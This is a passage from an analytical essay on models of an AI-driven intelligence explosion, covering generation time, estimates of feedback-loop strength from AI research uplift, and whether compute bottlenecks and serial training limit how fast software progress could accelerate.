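Generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the cycle times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth cycle takes 1/n² years, all the cycles together take only about 1.6 years. Adding 1 to A each cycle would then be enough for a singularity, and so would adding only 1/n. In this model, infinite growth comes almost entirely from shorter cycles. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that bigger improvements don't necessarily make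 cycles shorter.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

An old model of computer hardware illustrates the effect of generation time. In it, AI researchers take over the work of speeding up the computers they run on. Each doubling of computing speed doubles the researchers' own speed, which halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take 1 year, 0.5 years, 0.25 years and so on, and computing speed would become infinite after four years.

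With two minutes left in the four years, the researchers would have completed twenty doublings. They would then have one minute to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips twice as fast again.

If no cycle can take less than three months, the doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and every later one also takes 0.25 years. Speed has risen 32-fold after four years and about 500-fold after five, and it keeps rising 16-fold every year. This is very fast but ordinary exponential growth, because the doubling time stops shrinking in the fourth year.

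*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) introduced this idea, with more detailed equations than the example here. In its model, the cost of computing halves every four years at first, and society spends a fixed amount each year on artificial computer scientists, who make costs fall faster. If the yearly budget is large enough to match the human computer science community within a year at initial prices, the artificial community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21.5, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not expect an actual infinity, because infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

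His equations have no minimum time for making a chip. Language models face a similar wait for each training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined this delay. Its central guess was that, once AI does all AI research, software efficiency would have to double five times before the pace of software progress doubled. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which they can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten training instead of making the model smarter. Doubling the pace then takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so progress still accelerates.

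The delay matters more if AI takes over research suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. In one of Forethought's spreadsheet models, software efficiency reaches infinity after about 5 months if new ideas take effect at once, about 10 months if training initially takes 30 days, and about 16 months if it initially takes 100 days. But training time keeps falling in these models, with no minimum. Ord expects there to be a minimum, and if there is, efficiency no longer reaches infinity in these models either.

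Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a continuous equation and gets a threshold much like Fermi's k. The reproduction number is

R = χa/σ,

where a is how much a gain in AI capability raises research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. If R is above 1, a small extra gain in capability leads to larger gains later. But however much money and staff a developer adds, the extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. With R = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, that is at most 44% a year. With a one-month cycle, it is almost ninefold.

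### The phases of an explosion

If generation time has a minimum, an intelligence explosion would probably go through several kinds of growth. Ord considers a loop in which each cycle multiplies A by the same factor. At first people do all the research and A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the cycles are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally A levels off as it approaches some limit.

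For example, if each cycle improves A by 50% and takes a year, A grows 1.5-fold a year. If AI shortens the cycle to a month, A grows about 130-fold a year. A forecaster who looked only at the years when the cycle was shortening would see the growth rate climb steeply and might well fit a curve that goes to infinity.

The final limit could come from chips, the type of neural network or training data, long before AI reaches any ultimate limit on intelligence. Burtsev reaches a similar ending by assuming that σ rises as a research approach runs out of good ideas, which eventually pushes R below 1. A new approach could then restart the process.

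Ord estimates that redesigning scaffolding can take seconds, but that loop soon runs out of gains if the model itself stays the same. The generation time that matters is that of a loop that can keep producing gains.

### The choice of scale

All of these models require a numerical measure of A, and the choice of measure can change the shape of the curve. The standard example is chess, where players are usually scored by Elo rating, a logarithm of playing strength. If a program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 each year.

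According to Erdil and colleagues, Jones's equation suits a scale on which exponentially growing research effort eventually produces exponentially growing A. If such effort has produced steady Elo gains, then A should measure playing strength rather than Elo. With Elo, the estimated return to research would fall towards zero even though the programs were still improving steadily.

Taking a logarithm can turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth, so a claim that "progress is accelerating" means little unless the scale is stated. Taking a logarithm can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without limit also rises without limit. Ord therefore thinks the test for singular growth is more robust than the test for acceleration.

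Some scales produce infinities that mean very little. An AI that gets 90% of its tasks right makes an error once in 10 tasks on average. At 99% it makes one in 100, and at 100% the number of tasks between errors is infinite. Measured in tasks per error, this is a singularity, even though the success rate has risen by only 10 percentage points. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can be (in human working time) before a model becomes unreliable at it, has the same weakness. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be poor at learning on the job or at original work.

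Measuring efficiency instead of intelligence avoids part of this problem, but as Ord notes, the equation with L = C·A then describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no change in how clever each AI researcher is. Real progress could be faster, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. But unlimited AI labour at a fixed level of intelligence might still fail at tasks whose answers can't be checked reliably.

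### Uses and misuses

Jones's equation is the right model for asking whether software progress would accelerate with computing power held fixed, and how sensitive the answer is to λ and β. It is reliable only over the range of A in which someone has measured λ and β. The most obvious misuse is to treat the date when A becomes infinite as the date of a real event. A subtler one is to keep running the equation after its doubling time has become shorter than the generation time. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the doubling time falls to three months after ten doublings. If a generation takes three months, any forecast beyond that point depends on researchers having help from models that nobody has trained yet.

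Models with explicit cycles are better for estimating the loop's maximum speed. It is a mistake to treat the absence of a singularity in these models as reassurance. Ord himself warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up of research could be dangerous.

Burtsev's model helps to distinguish fast progress from self-sustaining progress. With enough money and chips, a developer can improve its models very quickly even when R is below 1, while a loop with R just above 1 can at first look like ordinary progress. The steepness of a benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence about whether a loop is self-sustaining.

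Near the threshold, none of the models can support a confident prediction. If estimates of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 could each be off by 0.1, the true values might be λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, and each doubling would then take 7% longer than the last instead of 7% less. Measurements over a limited period also can't prove that growth is singular, because whether A reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has yet observed. Generation time is easier to measure, since a developer knows when it started work on a model and when that model began to help with the next one. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report it, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

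## Estimating how strong the feedback loop is

Nobody can observe the exponents λ and β directly. But if algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates for some years, Jones's equation makes the ratio of those rates equal to λ/β:

return to research = g(A) / g(R),

where g(A) is the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g(R) that of research effort. Both are logarithmic rates, so something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10, and something that doubles grows at ln 2, or about 0.69. If A triples every year while effort doubles, the return is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6.

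### Returns in past software research

In 2024 Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated the return for several areas of software, measuring effort by the number of researchers in each area. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, builds on these estimates. The last column below converts each estimate into the amount of work the next doubling of efficiency takes, relative to the previous one.

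| Area | Return to research (central estimate) | Work for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 2.4 times as much |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.2 times |

If AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI labour, progress speeds up wherever the next doubling takes less than twice the work, which means a return above 1. Four of the five areas meet this condition. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant to frontier AI, but the estimated return there has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over the research takes a month. With a return of 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before,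 and efficiency doubles about seven times in the first year. With a return of 2.4, each doubling takes a third less time than the one before, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after three months.

For language models, Forethought had only a preliminary analysis from Epoch AI, which suggested a return at least as high as for image recognition. It had better evidence on the pace of progress. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model at a given level halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank. Eth and Davidson used a halving time of 6 months for both. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, so full automation could cause an intelligence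 explosion even if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

A count of researchers is a poor measure of research effort, as Forethought acknowledges, because their average quality may have changed. It also leaves out the computers they use. Suppose that A triples every year, staff doubles, and the computing power for experiments quadruples. If staff and computing power count equally, research effort grows 2.8-fold a year, and the return is 1.06, compared with 1.6 based on staff alone. Slightly faster growth in computing power would put the return below the threshold.

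### A condition with three parts

Cunningham and colleagues therefore count three inputs as research effort: staff, experimental compute (computing power used to test ideas), and the computing power that runs AI researchers. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, because a company trying to get the most research for its money will shift spending between inputs until an extra dollar adds the same amount of research everywhere. At that point, 1% more of an input with 30% of the budget produces 0.3% more research effort.

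They also split the loop through AI labour into two links: a rise in A makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(λ/β) × u × v > 1.

Here v is how many ECI points a model gains when A rises by one logarithmic unit, and u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition is equivalent to the earlier rule that the strengths of the feedback loops must add up to more than 1. The direct loop has a strength of 1−β and the loop through AI now has a strength of λuv, so the total exceeds 1 when λuv exceeds β.

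To estimate the return to research, λ/β, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that pretraining efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, because staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The return is then ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

They set v at 6.5, the slope of the line relating models' ECI scores to the logarithm of their training compute. This assumes that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute at every scale. A 1% rise in A adds 0.065 points to the ECI score, and doubling A adds about 4.5.

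The third quantity, u, is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues first calculate the threshold it must exceed to meet the condition. Given the other two values, this is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per ECI point. At exactly that value, a 1% rise in A adds 0.065 points, which add 1% to research effort, and the extra effort eventually raises A by another 1%, matching the initial gain.

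One ECI point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported getting four times as much done with AI as without it. That is an uplift of (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%, per point. Multiplying the three quantities gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

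The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from helping marginally to doing much of the programming. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 30% and the last eight accounted for the rest of the gain, the recent return would be about 14% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising, and two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham, describe the calibration as a very loose first draft that can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

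### Why uplift overstates the gain in research

The fourfold figure describes how much more work people get done, but their work is only one input to research. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for chips to become free and for experiments to finish.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a simple way to adjust for this. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research effort grows by roughly the square root of the uplift to labour. A fourfold uplift then only doubles research effort, or about 4% per point over 16 points instead of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight is one third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 3% per point.

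The fourfold figure may also be too high as a measure of labour. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, well-informed Anthropic employees think the multiplier is closer to 1.5 than 4. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about the speed and the value that AI adds, since finishing more tasks doesn't help much if the extra ones hardly matter. Respondents reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. But Kwa calculates from the amount of code Anthropic produces that coding agents alone must have more than doubled its researchers' effective output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

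### How far the verdict depends on the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly rise in A. They also list two estimates that cover post-training as well as pretraining, 3.5-fold and tenfold, but don't run their calibration with them. The table below extends their arithmetic to these estimates, keeping the growth of research effort at threefold a year and v at 6.5. Each cell gives the strength of the loop, with 1 as the threshold.

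| Rise in research effort over the 16 points | A rises 3-fold a year | 3.5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Tenfold progress raises the return to research to ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls from 15% to about 7% per point, so 9%, which fell short before, now exceeds it. Changing the estimate of how fast algorithms improve is enough to reverse the conclusion, even if the estimate of how useful AI is to researchers stays the same.

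The only cell above 1 combines the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress with the assumption that a fourfold uplift means four times the research effort. It also uses a 2026 estimate of algorithmic progress but an older estimate of how fast research effort is growing, and that growth has probably sped up since. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing fivefold a year, tenfold algorithmic progress gives a return of 1.4 and a threshold of 11%, so 9% is again too low.

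The loop therefore looks weaker than the threshold on most combinations of these inputs, but the estimates differ by a factor of seven. Better measurement of u would help most. A developer could measure it by giving a random half of its teams a new model a month early and comparing their research progress with that of the other half.

The calibration also leaves out the economic feedback loops and the chance that more capable models find ways to run more AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller models, these could raise the total feedback strength above 1 even if the main loop stays below it.

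### Narrow gains and growth spurts

A loop can pass the threshold and keep going even if models improve only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call the capabilities that feed back into research "narrow" and those that raise economic output "broad". Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones kept improving at their old pace. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains where answers are easy to check, as in software, games and mathematics, and slower gains in messier work.

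Even if A is accelerating, broad capabilities accelerate only if improvements in A keep carrying over to them. Suppose the loops in AI research add up to 1.1, so A is accelerating. If each 1% rise in A also makes further rises 0.2% less effective at improving broad capabilities, the total for broad capabilities is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. That is below 1, so they don't accelerate. This could happen if better algorithms and more compute were enough to make AI superhuman at optimising algorithms, but practical work such as nursing or running a business needed data that nobody had collected.

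*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) similarly argues that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The main reply is that narrow research could find something with broad effects. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is trying to raise benchmark scores and discovers how to make models learn from very few examples while in use. That would help in almost every job. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is, so a narrow acceleration is a reason to expect less progress than the benchmarks suggest, but not to expect little.

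An acceleration can also be temporary. AI might improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model, and the others would then limit the overall gain. Suppose a training run has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that part cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, which makes A 1.8 times as high. A second tenfold improvement in the same part cuts the total to 50.5, which raises A by only 9%. The loop could be above the threshold during the first improvement and far below it during the second. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

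Some algorithms also have a natural limit. A kernel that already reaches half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance can at most double in speed.

There is some evidence that AI agents exhaust the easy improvements quickly. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. People who work on this problem estimate that human labour costs roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. One would expect this pattern before a growth spurt ends. A new model might then find more easy improvements, in which case progress would come in a series of spurts. However, the experiment covered a single task that people had already optimised heavily, and the agents' curve comes from one run.

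### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already superhuman in some narrow areas and helps to improve itself. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive results come with sharply diminishing returns, and that developers already need exponentially growing resources to keep up the present pace. Because ideas get harder to find, better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data.

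Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own calibration implies that the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. Naam's larger gap corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The bottom row of the sensitivity table has values in that range when A rises 3- or 3.5-fold a year.

Another estimate gives the same range without using surveys of uplift. Cunningham and colleagues cite work which implies that one extra ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. By the spending rule, its effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. No developer publishes this share. If it were a tenth, u would be 1.5% to 3%, and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, as Naam says.

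However, that share will probably rise above a tenth if AI labour keeps getting more useful. If half of research spending went on AI labour, the same calculation would give a loop strength of 0.5 to 1. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests the share is rising fast, although it may have started from almost nothing. Naam's figure could therefore be right for early 2026 but out of date within a year or two.

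More recent evidence also counts against him. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) reports on an 11-week investigation inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigators estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

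The three-part model lets us compare this result with Naam's. Even a loop below the threshold amplifies progress that comes from outside. If its strength is s, each ECI point gained from extra staff or chips eventually leads to s more points, those lead to s² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1−s) points. A loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would therefore speed up progress by only 11% to 25% in the long run. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which implies a strength of about 0.44. That is close to the 0.56 from the original calibration and well above Naam's range.

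The comparison is rough because it assumes the new pace has settled. If AI labour jumped once and then stopped improving, progress would speed up for a while even with a weak loop. The comparison also can't identify a loop above the threshold, because such a loop never settles at a steady pace. METR's estimates of the speed-up run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and 1.1 would fit Naam's figure. Anthropic also redacted most of METR's most informative evidence from the published version.

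Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks the doubling implies a far larger uplift to labour than surveys earlier in the year suggested. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, algorithms are only one input to capability, and easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

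Naam concedes that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His argument is strongest against the claim that the loop is already self-sustaining, because neither the original calibration nor the doubled pace at Anthropic shows that it is. The size of his gap is harder to defend, because it requires AI to have contributed much less to Anthropic's recent progress than METR's central estimate implies.

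## Checking whether computing power limits the speed

Naam's argument is about how much a better model helps with research. Another objection would hold even if AI could do everything a human researcher does. Researchers have to test changes to a training recipe, and tests need chips. A million AI researchers could waste less computing power on each test, but only up to a point. After that, the same chips would bring less progress each year because ideas get harder to find.

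The AI researchers need chips too, so a developer with a fixed stock has to divide it between running them and running experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily AI labour can stand in for experimental compute.

### The ceiling on speed

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ).

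Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits the pace no matter how much labour is added.

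With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If compute is fixed, the function becomes Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). Ten times the labour raises the pace to 1.8, and a hundred times raises it to 1.98. As labour grows without limit, the last term approaches zero and the pace approaches 2. With equal weights and any σ below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Research labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
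|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

A thousandfold rise in labour is realistic. Leading AI developers now employ thousands of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, one such developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them.

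*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, sets out this objection and then argues against it. It reports that economists' estimates for other industries would cap software progress at between about 2 and 100 times its present pace, depending on the estimate. One estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a cap of about six times.

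Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year, on the same hardware. If algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, it would have to improve at an average of about ten times today's pace. Of the ceilings of 2, 6 and 32 times today's pace, only 32 is high enough to allow this.

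### What four developers' spending suggests

The manufacturing figure may have little to do with AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They assumed that a developer buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, the developer shifts towards compute, and the size of the shift gives σ. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

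With research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the developer's frontier models. In this version σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

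The two results differ because the two inputs had opposite price trends. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers, and developers spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when one input can replace the other. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share on an input that is getting more expensive suggests that other inputs cannot replace it.

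For a loop running on fixed compute, the condition for accelerating growth depends on which version is right. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates under the usual condition that the return to research is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and Whitfill and Wu show that growth can then explode only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

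There is some evidence against the first version. If it were correct, adding the size of frontier models to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely. The second version has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a news report that OpenAI's was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every developer and every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

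The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and fell from 2.58 to 0.89 under a different method. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1. Their study does show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

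### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that they do. An earlier estimate held that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small modern language model one at a time with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7.

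Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs and transformers across a range of sizes. The LSTM was the leading type of network for language before 2017, and the transformer has since replaced it. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If this trend is extended to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, the compute saving is about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more in larger runs, saved another 3.7-fold. Altogether, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain at that scale, but only about 20-fold in very small training runs.

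If a developer trains the same transformer recipe every year with more and more compute, its efficiency compared with an LSTM seems to rise by about 63% a year, even without any new ideas. This part of the measured progress stops if compute stops growing. Chan and colleagues accept that estimates of the return to research may therefore be too high, since they come from years when compute grew fast.

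Limited compute could also lead researchers to discard good ideas, because an improvement that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small test. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly reports that the algorithms that most improve capabilities at scale tend to take the most compute to find and validate.

Progress could continue even with a fixed stock of chips. A developer would keep all the efficiency gains already available at its current scale, and a new design as important as the transformer could bring more. The 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (weights), and large models have billions. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023.

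### Smaller experiments and better ones

One of Forethought's replies to the objection is that research needs experiments rather than chips, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs double, neither becomes a bottleneck, and the condition for acceleration is again a return to research above 1.

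This reply fails if experiments have to stay near the frontier. An experiment that uses 1% of the computing power of the largest training run uses as many chips after an algorithmic advance as before. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is good evidence against a σ of zero, but it is weaker evidence against 0.71 because research labour grew over the same period. If the number of experiments had halved while labour grew tenfold, algorithmic progress would still be 1.5 times as fast under the function with σ = 0.71 and equal weights.

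Gundlach and colleagues' results offer better support for small experiments. They found the transformer's growing advantage using tiny models, by comparing how quickly each design improved with size. A researcher who measures that rate of improvement, and not just which design performs better at one size, can therefore detect some large-scale gains with little compute. However, they already knew that the transformer works at scale. An unfamiliar design might look just as good in small tests and then fall short at large scale.

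AI systems doing research might also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. If better judgement makes each experiment five times as informative, the ceiling becomes five times as high, so even with σ = 0.5 it rises from 2 to 10. Forethought cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. Their median answer was six times, slightly above the ceiling for σ = 0.71. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and agents have so far done worst at research judgement. However, Chan and colleagues cite work in which, in some situations, AI was more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

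Davidson also has good reasons to distrust estimates of σ from manufacturing. Those estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and AI could change it a thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, probably because firms learn to reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers might reorganise within days or weeks. These are reasons to be unsure about σ, but they don't show that it is close to 1.

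For that, Forethought relies mostly on a judgement about how high the ceilings are. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would manage less than thirtyfold. This puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a lower ceiling. He adds that it is enough for one route to better AI, such as better scaffolding or training data, to avoid the bottleneck. Scaffolding looks like a poor candidate because its gains soon run out. Overall, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%.

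### Whether labour and compute are balanced today

All these ceilings depend on the starting point. Setting both inputs to 1 with equal weights means assuming that neither is much scarcer than the other today.

With the wrong weights, the function can understate how much extra labour would speed up progress. Suppose a company had today's chips but only one, rather slow researcher. With equal weights on labour and compute and σ = 0.71, the function implies that unlimited labour would speed up the company's progress less than sixfold. But today's developers, with the same chips and thousands of staff, surely progress far more than six times as fast as that company would. The weight on compute should be close to zero in this case, because labour would be so scarce that extra chips would hardly help.

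Real developers are not in that position, because they spend heavily on both salaries and chips. The spending rule Cunningham and colleagues use gives a better estimate of the weights than assuming they are equal. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of research spending, or about two thirds. With that weight, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83, and from 2 to 1.5 at σ = 0.5. The lower end of Davidson's preferred range then no longer allows the tenfold pace his definition requires, unless experiments also use less compute or get better.

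The weights matter even when σ is exactly 1 and there is no ceiling. A thousandfold rise in labour then speeds up progress tenfold if labour's weight is a third, compared with 32-fold if it is a half. Ho and Whitfill calculate that the return to research has to be multiplied by labour's weight, which cuts it to a third of its value. Their estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025 falls from about 0.96 to 0.32. Their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which were above 1, all fall below 1.

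History is evidence against a low σ between labour and total computing power. Compute has grown much faster than research staff for over a decade. If the two were strong complements, labour would by now be so scarce that chips would take a shrinking share of developers' budgets, but their share has grown. This argument doesn't apply if the input is near-frontier experiments instead of total compute, because the number of those experiments has not grown in the same way.

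### Training time and insights that come in sequence

Some delays would remain even if chips were plentiful. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Epoch AI found that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months probably make no economic sense, and if the trend continues, frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027.

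A developer in a hurry could train for less time, but on a fixed stock of chips that means less training compute. To cut a run from 90 days to 9 and still produce an equally good model, the developer would need a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is about two years' progress if efficiency triples every year. In Forethought's study of retraining, the added time doesn't prevent an explosion, but if runs initially last 100 days, the explosion takes more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. Developers can also keep improving one model through post-training instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

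Trammell points out that training has serial depth, meaning that many of its calculations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but past a certain point only faster chips or other technical advances make each run shorter. Research has the same structure. If an advance requires twenty week-long experiments, and each result determines what to try next, the advance takes at least twenty weeks however many researchers are available.

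Amdahl's law, from parallel computing, gives the general limit. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, then N workers can speed up the whole by at most

1/(s + (1−s)/N).

With s at 10%, even unlimited workers make the work only ten times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies this to people working with AI agents and treats the sequential part as the decisions too novel for the agent to make. Human effort then grows in proportion to task size, and better agents only reduce the ratio. As Liang says, this result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, and it would not apply to an AI that could make the novel decisions itself. Such an AI might also think much faster than a person, which would shorten the sequential thinking but not the sequential experiments.

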